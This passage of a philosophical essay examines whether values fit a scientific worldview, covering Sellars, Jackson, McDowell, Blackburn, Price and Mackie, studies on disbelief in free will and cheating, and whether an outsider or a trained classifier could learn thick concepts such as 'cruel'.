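Koons thinks Sellars was wrong to derive every moral principle from the supreme one. He gives everyday principles an authority of their own and keeps the supreme principle for resolving conflicts between them. On his account, a person who sees that a friend is in trouble can conclude that she shall go and help, without first proving that this maximises welfare. This is closer to how people reason, and Sachs agrees with it. But it becomes more important to know what happens when two groups start from different everyday principles, because facts about welfare alone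 would no longer settle all their disputes.

### Whether moral talk rests on a mistake

In a 1951 essay, Sellars discussed the inference from "everyone ought to do this" to "I ought to do this". He thought people learn to make it because they are already disposed to act on the thought of everybody doing the same. But the inference makes an obligation look like a relation in the world between people and actions that holds whatever anyone intends. Olen and Turner (2016), in *Was Sellars an error theorist?*, point out that Sellars called this reasoning a "syntactical disguise" that embodies a "mistake", yet regarded it as essential to the moral point of view. They trace the idea to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who held that moral ideals are social facts that appear to individuals as demands from outside.

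An error theorist in the usual sense holds that moral claims are meant to describe special facts and are all false because there are no such facts. Klemick argues that neither Sellars nor Olen and Turner's version of him fits this description. Sellars expanded the essay the following year and withdrew the claim that using "ought" correctly involves a mistake. The mistake is the theory that people who say "ought" are describing a relation, and someone can reason correctly about her duties without holding that theory.

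Klemick calls Sellars a quasi-realist. Quasi-realists deny that moral claims describe moral facts, but explain why people may still call some of those claims true. Sellars can call moral claims true because he holds that a statement is true if the rules of the language make it correct to assert, given the relevant information. A plain "I shall" is neither true nor false, since nobody can contradict it. But if one member of the Society says "we ought to buy the marsh", another can call it false, and the shared aim and the facts about cranes determine who is right. So Sellars treats "causing pain is prima facie wrong" as something that can be true, like "snow is white", though he doesn't think it pictures the world the way a factual statement does.

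Olen and Turner also disagree with Klemick about the future of moral talk. They take the language of intentions to be part of an explanation of human action. If it is, Sellars's trust in science commits him to replacing it once scientists can explain action better. Klemick replies that Sellars never meant "ought" to explain anything. When a hockey fan says "I shall go to the game tomorrow", the sentence isn't true or false, so no description of the fan has the same meaning. Scientists might still fully explain why the fan said it.

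Klemick's reading fits the texts better. It explains why Sellars wanted to add intentions to the finished scientific image without adding "more ways of saying what is the case". But Klemick admits that it still faces the problem of who "we" are. The rules of moral language make "you ought not to cause pain" correct only given the founding intention, so telling a complete outsider that it is true may be like telling a stranger that he ought to save the crane.

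### Counting a dolphin as one of us

Sellars says that recognising a "featherless biped or dolphin or Martian" as a person means thinking of it and oneself as belonging to a community. A member can have any anatomy but must be able to take part in meaningful discourse. Sellars adds that one could almost define a person as a being that has intentions.

Good behaviour alone would not show that a creature recognised a rule. Sellars distinguishes rules about what ought to be from rules about what someone ought to do. Dogs ought to come when their owners call, but a dog that comes isn't obeying that rule. Its owner has reasoned that the dog ought to come and will do so only if trained, so she ought to train it. Similarly, a dolphin that returns divers' lost equipment because its trainers reward it with fish isn't obeying a rule. If it also corrected younger dolphins that kept the equipment, and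 accepted correction when it kept some itself, there would be much better reason to think that it recognised the rule.

Suppose marine biologists establish all this, and a fisherman accepts all their findings but keeps netting dolphins. For Sellars, the fisherman lacks an intention that includes dolphins, but he need not have missed any fact. Philosophers who think that moral facts can be discovered would say that he has missed one.

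Whether he can consistently lack it depends on what he already intends. If he holds that we shall not kill anyone who can reason with us, the biologists' findings and the So-be-it rule commit him to sparing dolphins. A description can therefore settle whether a new creature counts, if the intention is general enough. But if he intends only that we shall not kill human beings, no description of dolphins will commit him to sparing them. Another speaker at the 2021 conference concludes that we-intentions cannot be the foundation of morality, because people must already know who ought to count as one of us before they can take up the moral point of view. Klemick reports that Sellars saw no reason to exclude any rational subject. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude someone, which is humane, but putting it there is already a moral decision.

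The test of discourse also leaves out infants, and animals that suffer but cannot talk. Sellars's account still allows people to care about their welfare, just as the Society's members intend the good of whooping cranes, which aren't members. But on this account the members answer to each other for how they treat the cranes, whereas many people think they owe something to the animals themselves.

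A Martian who knew only the scientific image could study the clinic and learn what its staff intend. From their aim and the thermometer reading, it could work out that the nurse will empty the fridge, using the same implications that she uses. But it would write "they intend" where she thinks "we shall". If she were away that morning, the Martian would know what she would have done, but this knowledge would give it no reason to empty the fridge itself.

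## Other accounts of how values fit a scientific world

Sellars held that a finished science could explain everything people do and still leave out the "shall" in the intention that leads the nurse to go to the fridge. Few of the philosophers he influenced have held both claims equally firmly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides them into at least two camps, sometimes called right-wing and left-wing Sellarsians, though the labels are not political.

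### Right-wing and left-wing Sellarsians

Sellars wrote that science "is the measure of all things" when it comes to describing and explaining the world. Right-wing Sellarsians, who include Paul and Patricia Churchland, Ruth Millikan and Jay Rosenberg, treat this as his central claim. Left-wing Sellarsians, such as Richard Rorty, Robert Brandom and John McDowell, stress that he limited the claim to describing and explaining. People also make promises, forbid things and hold each other to their word, and left-wing Sellarsians deny that anyone could restate the norms of these practices in scientific terms.

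O'Shea (2012), in *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature*, compares how Millikan and Brandom address what he considers the central problem Sellars left behind: how thinking that is subject to norms can be part of nature. Millikan draws on biology. In her view, a honeybee's dance that directs other bees away from nectar is a mistake, because bees inherited the dance from ancestors whose dances pointed the right way and so fed the hive. This standard applies whether or not anyone accepts it. Brandom starts instead from conversation, in which someone who says that it is raining commits herself to the street being wet, and her hearers can hold her to it or ask for her reasons.

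Neither Millikan's account nor Brandom's extends to values. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, as natural selection shaped it to do. By Millikan's standard the chick is working properly, but that doesn't settle whether anything about what it does is good. Brandom's speakers are more like people with duties. But he explains norms by how people treat each other's claims, and treating a claim as mistaken already involves a norm. He accepts that norms can be explained only by further norms, whereas a right-wing Sellarsian wants to know how norms began.

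Both camps can agree with Sellars that norms are not extra objects alongside electrons, so they differ less about what exists than their names suggest. They disagree about whether a causal history of norm-following creatures would leave anything for philosophers to explain.

### Jackson's definition of moral words

Frank Jackson, who invented the story of Mary in her black-and-white room, holds that moral words name properties that a complete description of the world would already cover. By a description he means one without words such as "good" or "wrong", which is also how Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* suggests picking out natural claims. He starts from a principle that philosophers call supervenience: two situations that are exactly alike in every descriptive respect can't differ morally. If one nurse did wrong by ignoring the frozen insulin, so did any other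 nurse in exactly the same position. The argument, part of which Brandom quotes in his notes on Jackson, runs roughly as follows:

1. Take any moral sentence E. Each possible world in which E is true has a complete description in purely descriptive terms.
2. Join all these descriptions with "or" to make one enormous descriptive sentence, D.
3. Wherever E is true, D is true, because D includes a description of that world.
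4. Wherever D is true, E is true. Otherwise two worlds with the same complete description would differ morally.
5. So E and D are true in exactly the same worlds, and moral properties are descriptive properties.

The last step moves from sentences about whole worlds to properties of particular things. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that the kind of supervenience Jackson relies on does not support this move, and that the stronger kinds that would are more doubtful. If a world contained two people who were exactly alike in every descriptive respect, though one was good and the other bad, that would be very odd, but it would not break a rule that only compares whole worlds with each other.

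Even if the argument works, D is far too long for anyone to state. *Necessarily Coextensive Predicates and Reduction* explains that Jackson therefore also needs a method for finding out which descriptive properties the moral ones are. He and Philip Pettit borrowed it from functionalists about the mind, who hold that words such as "belief" get their meaning from their place in folk psychology. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit propose that moral words get their meaning from their place in folk morality, the claims that people ordinarily accept about what is right, fair and so on.

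Suppose that folk morality consisted of just three sentences, adapted here from examples in van Roojen's *van Roojen Reviews Jackson and Pettit*:

- Other things being equal, a fair outcome is better than an unfair one.
- Lotteries are often fair.
- Other things being equal, someone who believes that one option is better than another prefers it.

The method replaces each moral term with a variable. Put x for the property of being fair and y for the relation of being better than:

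- Other things being equal, an outcome that has x stands in relation y to one that lacks x.
- Lotteries often have x.
- Other things being equal, someone who believes that one option stands in relation y to another prefers it.

The three sentences together, which contain no moral words, can be written as T(x, y). To be fair is to have the property x in the one pair (x, y) that makes T(x, y) true, and "better than" is defined as y in the same pair. Defining both at once is not viciously circular. Before knowing who was involved, a detective can likewise work out that one person forged a will and that a second person, whom the forger was bribing, hid it.

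The definition fails if several pairs fit. For example, x could be "suspenseful" and y "more exciting than". Suspenseful outcomes are usually more exciting than others, lotteries are often suspenseful, and people tend to prefer what they believe to be more exciting. So this toy theory can't distinguish fairness from suspense. Adding sentences would help, such as "It is fair to divide a cake equally among equally hungry people." But the more sentences the theory contains, the greater the risk that nothing fits them all. Williamson points out that if a folk morality is weak enough that something is sure to fit it, more than one thing may fit it.

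Jackson can reply that he means *mature* folk morality, the theory people would reach by criticising and revising what they now accept. That theory could be much richer than today's and free of its contradictions. But the reply depends on people reaching the same theory. Suppose the inhabitants of another planet reached a stable theory that tied "right" to honour, while people here reached one that tied it to welfare. Jackson would have to say that the two words name different properties, so a visitor who called duelling right would not be contradicting anyone here who called it wrong. Most people would think the two disagreed. Sellars had the same problem with groups that mean different people by "we".

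### McDowell's comparison with colours

The philosopher J. L. Mackie assumed that a real value would have to be like a shape, which an object has whether or not anyone can perceive it. He found it incredible that such a thing could also attract everyone who noticed it. In a 1985 essay, McDowell replied that Mackie should have compared values with colours. On a relational account of colour, whether a thing is red depends on how it looks to ordinary viewers, though any one of them can be wrong about it. McDowell thinks values are real in much the same way, but intelligible only to beings with a certain sensibility, such as people brought up to be shocked by cruelty.

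He recognises an important difference, which is that a red thing is disposed to cause a certain experience, whereas a cruel act *merits* a certain response. His example is danger. A physiologist can explain one person's fear of a charging bull and another's fear of buttons in the same way, by tracing signals through the body. But only the bull merits fear, and an explanation that omits this fails to make sense of the first person's reaction.

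Simon Blackburn, an English philosopher, objected to the comparison. If everyone's eyes changed so that tomatoes looked grey, we might well say that tomatoes had become grey, but cruelty would not become good if everyone came to enjoy it. McDowell can answer that this is why he speaks of merit, since people who enjoyed cruelty would be responding badly, however many of them there were.

This answer raises the question of who decides which things merit which responses. McDowell denies that anyone can step outside every ethical outlook to check one against the facts. People can only examine some of their responses in the light of others, like sailors repairing their ship at sea. A community with a thoroughly consistent taste for cruelty could therefore examine its responses this way and find no fault. McDowell can still say from his own outlook that its members are wrong, but he may have no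 argument that would persuade them. This seems less damaging given that people who trust evidence are in a similar position when they argue with someone who doesn't.

McDowell argues that his view keeps values within nature, because people acquire their sensibility through upbringing, as a "second nature", and there is nothing supernatural about an animal that can learn. In 2004, Mario De Caro and David Macarthur named a broader position of this kind "liberal naturalism". Liberal naturalists reject supernatural explanations but deny that the sciences are the only way to find out what the world contains. They count persons, artworks, institutions and values as part of the world, and add that scientists rely on some of these things, including norms of reasoning, whenever they do science.

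A critic may ask why a believer in ghosts couldn't defend them in the same way. Liberal naturalists can answer that ghosts supposedly move physical objects and so compete with physical explanations, whereas the cruelty of a remark has no physical effects beyond those of the sound waves and nerves involved. But then it is harder to see how someone could have wept *because* the remark was cruel. The best reply is probably that this explanation picks out a real pattern, as Dennett said of beliefs. The same person would still have wept if someone else had made an equally cruel remark in different words.

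### Blackburn and Price on what value words do

Jackson and McDowell both look for something in the world that value words stand for, but Blackburn and Huw Price think this is unnecessary. In Blackburn's view, a person who calls an act wrong expresses an attitude and presses others to share it, so a physicist who finds no wrongness in the world has not missed anything.

Blackburn can also explain supervenience, the principle from which Jackson starts. People use moral talk to help them choose between actions based on what those actions are like. They would defeat this purpose if they approved of one action and condemned another that was exactly like it. On this account, supervenience is a rule that sensible people follow when they form attitudes, and it doesn't support the idea that moral words name descriptive properties.

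The main objection comes from the British philosopher Peter Geach. Consider this argument:

1. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
2. Lying is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is plainly valid, but a person can accept the "if" sentence without disapproving of lying. If "wrong" expresses disapproval only when someone asserts that lying is wrong, the word seems to change its meaning partway through the argument, so the conclusion should not follow.

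Blackburn suggested that the "if" sentence expresses an attitude towards combinations of attitudes. Someone who accepts it objects to disapproving of lying without also disapproving of getting a little brother to lie. A person who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion then has a combination of attitudes that he himself objects to. Critics reply that this makes him a hypocrite, but that he ought to be contradicting himself. (Sellars avoided part of this problem by allowing logical words only inside the brackets of a "shall".)

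Price, an Australian philosopher, offers a more general answer. He distinguishes two things that people call representation. The first, e-representation, is keeping track of something in the surroundings, as a fuel gauge does. The second, i-representation, is what a sentence does when people can infer things from it, give reasons for it and put it after "if". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an earlier version of the idea appears in Sellars, who thought that some factual statements "picture" objects through a natural correspondence, like the one between a map and the land. For Price, "lying is wrong" is as good an i-representation as "snow is white", which is why Geach's argument is valid, but it doesn't follow that the sentence keeps track of anything. Price asks why creatures like us came to talk in this way rather than what wrongness is made of, and a scientist could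 answer his question.

Some value words clearly do track things, so this view may seem to go too far. For example, people use "cruel" fairly reliably in response to deliberately inflicted suffering. Price can accept this and say that the word has two functions, only one of which is tracking. His view is most convincing for "wrong" and "ought". How well it works for "cruel" depends on whether anyone can separate the two functions.

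### Mackie and Alex Rosenberg on error

Unlike Blackburn, Mackie was an error theorist in the usual sense. He thought that people who call torture wrong mean that it is wrong whatever anyone wants. In a 1977 book, he gave two main reasons to think all such claims are false. The first is that moral codes differ between societies, and differences in how people live explain this better than differences in moral insight. The second is that an objective value would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, since anyone who knew about it would thereby know what to do. He still thought that people should keep morality, as a useful invention.

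The philosopher Alex Rosenberg (not the Sellarsian Jay Rosenberg) argues that we have no reason to think our core moral norms are true. Nearly all societies share these norms, he argues, and they affect how well people survive and raise children, so natural selection would have favoured them whether or not they were true. He calls his position "nice nihilism". He thinks evolution has made most people reasonably nice, and he expects them to stay that way after they stop believing that morality is true.

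The most serious objection to Mackie concerns reasons for belief. The claim that people ought to believe what the evidence supports also seems true regardless of what anyone wants. If there are no such requirements, then Mackie's arguments give nobody a reason to accept his conclusion. He could reply that evidence makes a conclusion probable without anyone being required to believe it, and that people who want the truth will follow the evidence anyway. This position is consistent, but it implies that a person who doesn't care about the truth makes no mistake in ignoring the evidence, which Sellars would have denied.

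### Experiments on losing belief in free will

Rosenberg's claim that people would stay nice is a prediction about behaviour. Psychologists have tested a similar prediction about belief in free will, another part of the everyday view of persons that some scientists call an illusion.

Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, gave 30 students a passage by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read a passage that dismissed free will, and the other half read one about consciousness. The students then did 20 sums in their heads on a computer. They were told that a fault would make it show each answer unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read the attack on free will let the answer appear 14 times on average, and the others fewer than 10 times.

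A student could "cheat" on this task by doing nothing, so the researchers ran another experiment with 122 students. Some spent 15 minutes on determinist statements such as "Ultimately, we are biological computers", while others read statements in favour of free will or neutral facts about sugar cane. These students then marked their own answers to 15 test problems, shredded the sheets and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. Two further groups had an experimenter mark their work. The students who had read the determinist statements and paid themselves took the most money.

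In their published analysis, Vohs and Schooler used one data point per student, although they knew only the average payment for each small group of students who paid themselves. In a corrected manuscript, they report that the overall difference between the five conditions is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .068), but the difference between the determinist group and the rest is still significant (p = .01).

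Larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect. *Many Labs 5* repeated the Crick experiment with 621 people, following a preregistered plan. Reading the passage changed neither belief in free will nor cheating. Because belief didn't change, the result doesn't show whether changing it would affect cheating. However, the participants who believed least in free will were no more likely to cheat than the rest.

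Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020) came closer to answering this in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* Their first three online studies, with between 162 and 283 people each, failed to weaken belief in free will. In the last study, which had 982 people, those who thought about 15 statements against free will for a minute each had slightly weaker belief afterward, by 0.15 standard deviations. Everyone then solved 15 problems on paper, saw the answers and reported their own score, with a bonus for the top scorers. Those who had read the statements against free will claimed 9.88 correct answers on average, and the others claimed 10.11.

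Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (2022). On average, the experiments weakened belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations. Antisocial behaviour seemed to rise by 0.33, but the effect was large in small studies and almost absent in large ones. This pattern often appears when researchers publish successful experiments but not failed ones, and correcting for it reduced the estimate to zero. For cheating alone, eight experiments gave an estimate of 0.39, with a range of uncertainty from −0.12 to 0.91. That range includes both no effect and a large one, so the evidence for more cheating is weak, but nobody has ruled it out.

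Even the reported change in belief may not fully reflect what people believe. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, found that people who had read such a text still reported weaker belief in free will a week later. But the difference disappeared when the researchers made sure that participants did not connect the later questions with the earlier reading. Some participants had probably been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

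The effect on morals may be missing because people rarely use a general theory of free will when they judge someone. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For* that attacks on free will in general left moral judgements unchanged, but that these judgements depended heavily on whether people thought the particular person had been able to choose. *The Psychologist* describes studies in which belief in free will did not affect how generous people were or how often they cheated, but those who saw virtuous traits as central to who they were behaved better. These findings fit Sellars's view that values belong to what people intend, not to a theory they hold.

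Losing belief in free will might even have good effects. In *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed* (Rationale Magazine, 2026), a researcher reports two experiments in which people recalled hurting someone (260 participants) or being hurt by someone (262). Those who read arguments against free will were more forgiving of themselves or of the other person, but still held the wrongdoer responsible. They may, however, have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In a survey of 8,917 people, *Free Will Belief Predicts Individual and Societal Punitiveness Across 44 Countries* links stronger belief in free will to harsher views on punishment, but a survey can't show which causes which.

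These results give little support to the fear that scientific ideas about human beings will make us behave badly. They also give only limited support to Rosenberg, because a student who has spent 15 minutes doubting free will is very different from someone who has concluded after years of thought that nothing is morally wrong.

### What complete science would tell a learner about values

The four accounts differ over what a learner would be missing if it knew every scientific truth, including everything psychologists and historians could discover about people, but shared no human concerns.

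| Account | What the learner would know | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson | Every moral truth, once it had worked out mature folk morality and found what fits it | No facts, but perhaps the usual preference for what is better |
| McDowell | How people with an ethical upbringing respond, and what causes their responses | An understanding of what merits those responses |
| Blackburn and Price | What people do with value words, and why they began to use them | No facts, but the attitudes that the words express |
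| Mackie and Alex Rosenberg | That nothing is right or wrong, and why people think otherwise | Only the mistake |

On Jackson's account, the learner needs to know what people say as well as their physical makeup. If it knew only physics, it could in principle describe every world in which someone acts wrongly, but it would have no reason to group those worlds together. On Mackie's account, the learner can represent values without believing in them, much as a reader can predict what Sherlock Holmes would do next. An outsider who agrees with Blackburn can also predict people's moral judgements without making any.

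McDowell doubts that representing a value can be separated so neatly from respecting it. He holds that a kind person who sees that a friend is in trouble needs no further desire to be moved to help. On his view, someone who knows the same facts but feels no pull does not see the situation in the same way. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues found that people with strong psychopathic traits judge much as others do but choose differently, which seems to count against him. He could reply that such people have only learned to repeat what others would say. That reply would be much harder to defend if someone who felt no pull could still tell which acts other people would call cruel in cases quite unlike any they had met before.

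## Whether an outsider can learn what value words apply to

The word "cruel" expresses a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls an act cruel condemns it and also conveys roughly what kind of act it was, since cruelty always has something to do with suffering. Thin concepts such as good and wrong evaluate things but hardly describe them. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, suggests that the difference is one of degree, because almost anything can be good or bad, but far fewer things can be cruel or tactful.

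McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that some value words have no separate description that a learner with no human concerns could learn while ignoring the evaluation.

### McDowell's outsider

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that value judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs. On the version he attacked, a person who calls an act cruel detects a feature that the act has whatever anyone cares about, and also disapproves of it. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

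1. People can apply at least some value words correctly or incorrectly, and are not just venting their feelings.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, applying such a word correctly means responding to a feature that things have whatever anyone cares about.
3. If the word picks out such a feature, an outsider could in principle learn to apply it to new cases without even trying to understand the community's concern.
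4. For at least one of these words, no outsider could do this.
5. Therefore non-cognitivism is false.

The outsider is like an extremely detached anthropologist. She can record everything about the acts that villagers call cruel, but she doesn't try to work out why the villagers object to those acts. McDowell sees no difficulty in learning a value word without sharing the attitude behind it, as long as the learner tries to make sense of that attitude.

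Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, which gets much of its appeal from examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* repeats some from the philosopher Margaret Little. People can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone sensitive or forgetting to invite someone to a party. But a doctor who draws fluid from a patient's spine with a needle is not cruel, though it hurts. Little thinks nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common, and why the doctor's act is different, without using the concept of cruelty.

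Philosophers call this idea shapelessness. It is the thesis that the things an evaluative word applies to share no purely descriptive pattern. Väyrynen stresses in *Shapelessness in Context* that the thesis is not about human limitations. If cruel acts shared a descriptive pattern too complex for anyone to state or even think of, "cruel" would still have a shape.

McDowell argues that supervenience leaves open the possibility that some value words are shapeless, but he doesn't prove that any are. A cruel remark must differ descriptively from one that isn't cruel, but it doesn't follow that all cruel remarks are descriptively alike. Roberts concludes that there is no conclusive argument for or against shapelessness.

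The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, one of the non-cognitivists McDowell had in mind, rejected the fourth premise. He imagined a hard-bitten person who recognises the qualities that others call kind but doesn't admire them. When he meets someone with very similar qualities, he can predict that the others will call that person kind too. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes kind people have similar descriptive qualities, which McDowell denies. Blomberg also puts the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare has to defend a claim about every value word, while McDowell needs only one exception. That is fair in a dispute about non-cognitivism, but McDowell could then win with a word like "funny" and leave open whether an outsider could learn "cruel".

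### Williams's observer and Blackburn's reply

In a 1985 book, Bernard Williams connected McDowell's argument with thick concepts. He described an observer who understands a community's value word, and can anticipate how people will use it, without sharing their values. To do this, she has to grasp the point of the word in imagination. A historian who thinks duelling absurd, for example, might still imagine caring so much about honour, and so learn which remarks a gentleman would have taken as insults.

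J. E. J. Altham objected that if imagination is enough, the historian could coin a neutral word for exactly those remarks, which would separate the description from the evaluation after all. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, replies that the historian could apply the new word to unfamiliar remarks only by imagining the concern for honour again. Croom is probably right about how the historian would use the word. But Altham and Croom both allow that she could apply it correctly to new cases without caring about honour herself.

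Blomberg finds it unclear how grasping the point of a value word differs from accepting the evaluation. Croom answers that a person can see that an act calls for some evaluation without being committed to a favourable or an unfavourable one. A skilled bully, for example, must be good at recognising cruelty to choose the remark that will hurt most, but the cruelty attracts him.

Blackburn replied to McDowell by rejecting the second premise. He accepts that outsiders could not learn some value words, such as "funny", and sees no reason to expect everything funny to have a feature in common. He thinks people can still use such a word consistently. People who laugh at one joke but not another should worry if they can find no difference between the two, but they needn't find a feature shared by all the jokes they laugh at.

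Roberts discusses an example of Blackburn's in which some people say "fat" with a sneer but overlook the size of the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti because they admire him so much. An outsider who expected them to sneer at every fat person would be wrong about Pavarotti. Their attitude therefore helps determine whom the sneering word applies to, even though its descriptive part is simply "fat".

Blackburn's reply protects non-cognitivism, but it doesn't help an outsider learn what is funny. He thought that "cruel" and "courageous", unlike "funny", did have a descriptive shape. People who want to discourage cruelty have to know what kind of thing to warn others about, and a word with such a shape is easier to teach.

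### The argument from learning

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that moral words in general must have a shape. They point out that descriptive information constantly changes people's moral verdicts. Someone who hears that a woman broke a promise may judge she did wrong. If they then learn that she broke it to save a life, they may decide she did right, and they may change their mind again if they learn that many more people died as a result.

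Jackson, Pettit and Smith are arguing against moral particularists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, perhaps the strongest defensible form of particularism is the view that moral thought can be rational without depending on a supply of moral principles. Jackson, Pettit and Smith take particularists to be committed to shapelessness as well. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains their case against it, which comes to this:

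1. People learn a moral word from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it to new cases, and they do so fairly consistently.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common, which people picked up from the examples.
4. Moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like descriptively, so what the cases have in common must be descriptive.
5. Therefore moral words are not shapeless.

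The feature that the cases share may be complicated. Wittgenstein observed that games seem to have no single feature in common. One game may resemble a second in one way, and the second may resemble a third in another. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games then share the feature of having at least one of these points of resemblance. Tsu notes that this feature must be more than being on a list of all games, because the members of any collection, however random, are all on a list of its members. A list of past games also wouldn't help anyone recognise a new one.

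Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that if wrong acts shared no pattern at the descriptive level, it would be incredible that people apply the word "wrong" to them so consistently. They also appeal to how people argue. For example, people ask defenders of abortion why they oppose infanticide, and ask those who reject contraception as unnatural why they accept spectacles. This second argument is weaker, because people only need to give a relevant difference between the two cases to answer such challenges, and Blackburn's account of consistency already requires that.

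### What particularists reply

Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, denies that people who learn moral concepts from examples must be picking up the kind of similarity the argument requires. Tsu explains that Dancy relies on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on concepts. People identify a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin, which suggests that they compare an animal with typical birds rather than look for a feature every bird has. Dancy also appeals to connectionist models, networks of simple units that learn from examples.

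Dancy's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks learners must find one common feature. But being close enough to typical examples is itself a pattern. If a network can sort acts correctly from descriptions that contain no value words, an outsider could copy the network and get the same answers. Dancy's reply therefore makes it more likely that an outsider could learn the word.

Tsu also draws on John Horty's work on default reasoning. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will infer that Tweety flies, then withdraw the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, causing pain might be cruel by default, with an exception for medical treatment. A learner could pick up both the default and the exception from examples. Whether this amounts to a descriptive shape depends on whether the exceptions ever end.

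Roberts holds that anyone who believes in shapelessness must also believe that features change significance with context. For example, interrupting someone is usually tactless, but it can be tactful if it saves them from a blunder. Such examples don't show that there is no pattern. When two switches control a staircase light, pressing the upstairs one sometimes turns the light on and sometimes turns it off, yet a four-row table covers every case.

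Jay Garfield objects that people could hardly learn a pattern so complex that nobody has managed to state it. But people recognise faces without being able to say how, so failing to state a pattern is weak evidence that they haven't learned it.

Another reply, which Tsu takes from McDowell, is that the acts may have nothing in common except the way a community responds to them. In Tsu's example, an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees an act of filial piety, but a visitor could watch several such dances without understanding why anyone would call them that. The visitor lacks what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the shared interests and reactions that make it natural to group these acts together.

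This seems to be the particularists' best reply, but it also suggests that a visitor should study the people as well as the dances. A psychologist can describe people's reactions without sharing them. McDowell could say that his outsider, unlike this visitor, doesn't try to understand the community's concern. That would save his fourth premise but limit it to learners who ignore their most useful evidence.

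### Whether the pattern is hard to find or missing

Roberts points out that McDowell's outsider might fail because the pattern is very hard to find or because there is no pattern. She compares several definitions of "tactful", including these two:

- An act is tactful if it has a certain descriptive feature T and is good because it has T. On Hare's version of this, everything with T is good, so an outsider could learn the word by looking for T.
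- An act is tactful if it is good because of some features of a certain sort, such as those that have to do with concern for people's feelings. The meaning of the word does not specify which features of that sort make an act good.

The second definition allows for a complete descriptive pattern that is not part of the word's meaning. An outsider could find this pattern, though it is very unlikely. A philosopher who wants to rule out that possibility has to claim that no such pattern exists.

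That claim implies, as Roberts accepts, that two acts could share all their own descriptive features and yet only one of them be tactful, because of something in their surroundings. To guarantee that both were tactful, we would have to compare the whole worlds in which they occurred. But people judge tact after noticing a few things about a room and the people in it. They could not judge it as well as they do if something anywhere in the world could easily make a difference.

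Väyrynen doubts that shapelessness is unique to value words. Perhaps nobody can say what pains have in common across all creatures without using the concept of pain. If so, the shapelessness of "cruel" might not show anything special about values. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, point out that tin openers are physical objects, though physics has no way to group them.

A learner could see why a small key and an electric machine both count as tin openers only if it knew that people keep food in tins and want to get it out, but it would not need to want any food itself. Similarly, a learner may need to know what people mind about cruelty without having to mind it too.

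### Four claims about "cruel"

Much of this debate runs together four claims:

1. No short description fits all cruel acts and nothing else.
2. No finite description does so, however long.
3. No learner could find, from examples, a pattern that would let it recognise new kinds of cruel act.
4. Someone who found the pattern would have no reason to care about it without sharing the concern behind the word.

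Suppose a programmer trains a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on thousands of short accounts of what people did. Several people have marked each account "cruel" or "not cruel". In every account marked "cruel", the victim suffers. The classifier then receives an account of a man who, to amuse his friends, writes cheerful letters to an old woman in the name of her missing son. The letters make her happy, and she dies without learning the truth. Most people would probably call this cruel.

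The letters are hard to cover with a short definition. "Deliberately causing needless pain" leaves out both the letters, because the woman feels no pain, and the forgotten invitation. The programmer might add acts that would cause pain if the victim found out, but that would include a friend who kindly praises a terrible singer. Croom gives a similar example for courage. A man who firmly slaps crying babies in a hospital so that he can read in peace shows strength and determination in the face of conflict, but he isn't brave. McDowell and the particularists have made a strong case that there is no short definition. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can agree, since they allow the pattern to be enormously complex.

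A finite description can be very long. The trained classifier consists of a very large set of numbers and instructions for calculating with them, which together determine how it will label any account. If its labels always matched what a particular person would say, those numbers and instructions would be a finite description of how she uses the word. Some such description must exist if her answers depend on her brain, because her brain is finite too. Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore have good grounds for their claim about how people use "cruel". They have not shown that a finite description would capture which acts *are* cruel, because the person, or the people who marked the accounts, could be mistaken. To represent a value, however, a learner only has to track how people use the word and the reasons they give.

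Even if there is a finite description of what a value word applies to, a learner may be unable to find it from examples. Someone who sees only coded messages may never discover the rule behind them, even though the rule is short. The argument from learning gives good reason to think that human beings find a pattern in examples of cruelty. But children who learn the word already fear pain and hate being left out, so their success doesn't show that a learner without such feelings could do the same. McDowell has not shown that such a learner would fail, either.

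How the classifier labels the letters probably depends on what its accounts contain. If they record only injuries, cries and pulse rates, it will label the letters kind. If they also record what people hope for and whom they trust, it may learn from cases of mockery and false promises that playing with someone's hopes is cruel, and so label the letters correctly. Researchers can test this by leaving every case of one kind out of a model's training examples and then checking how the model labels such cases. Success would show that a learner can find enough of the pattern to recognise that kind of case, while failure would show only that this model missed it with these examples.

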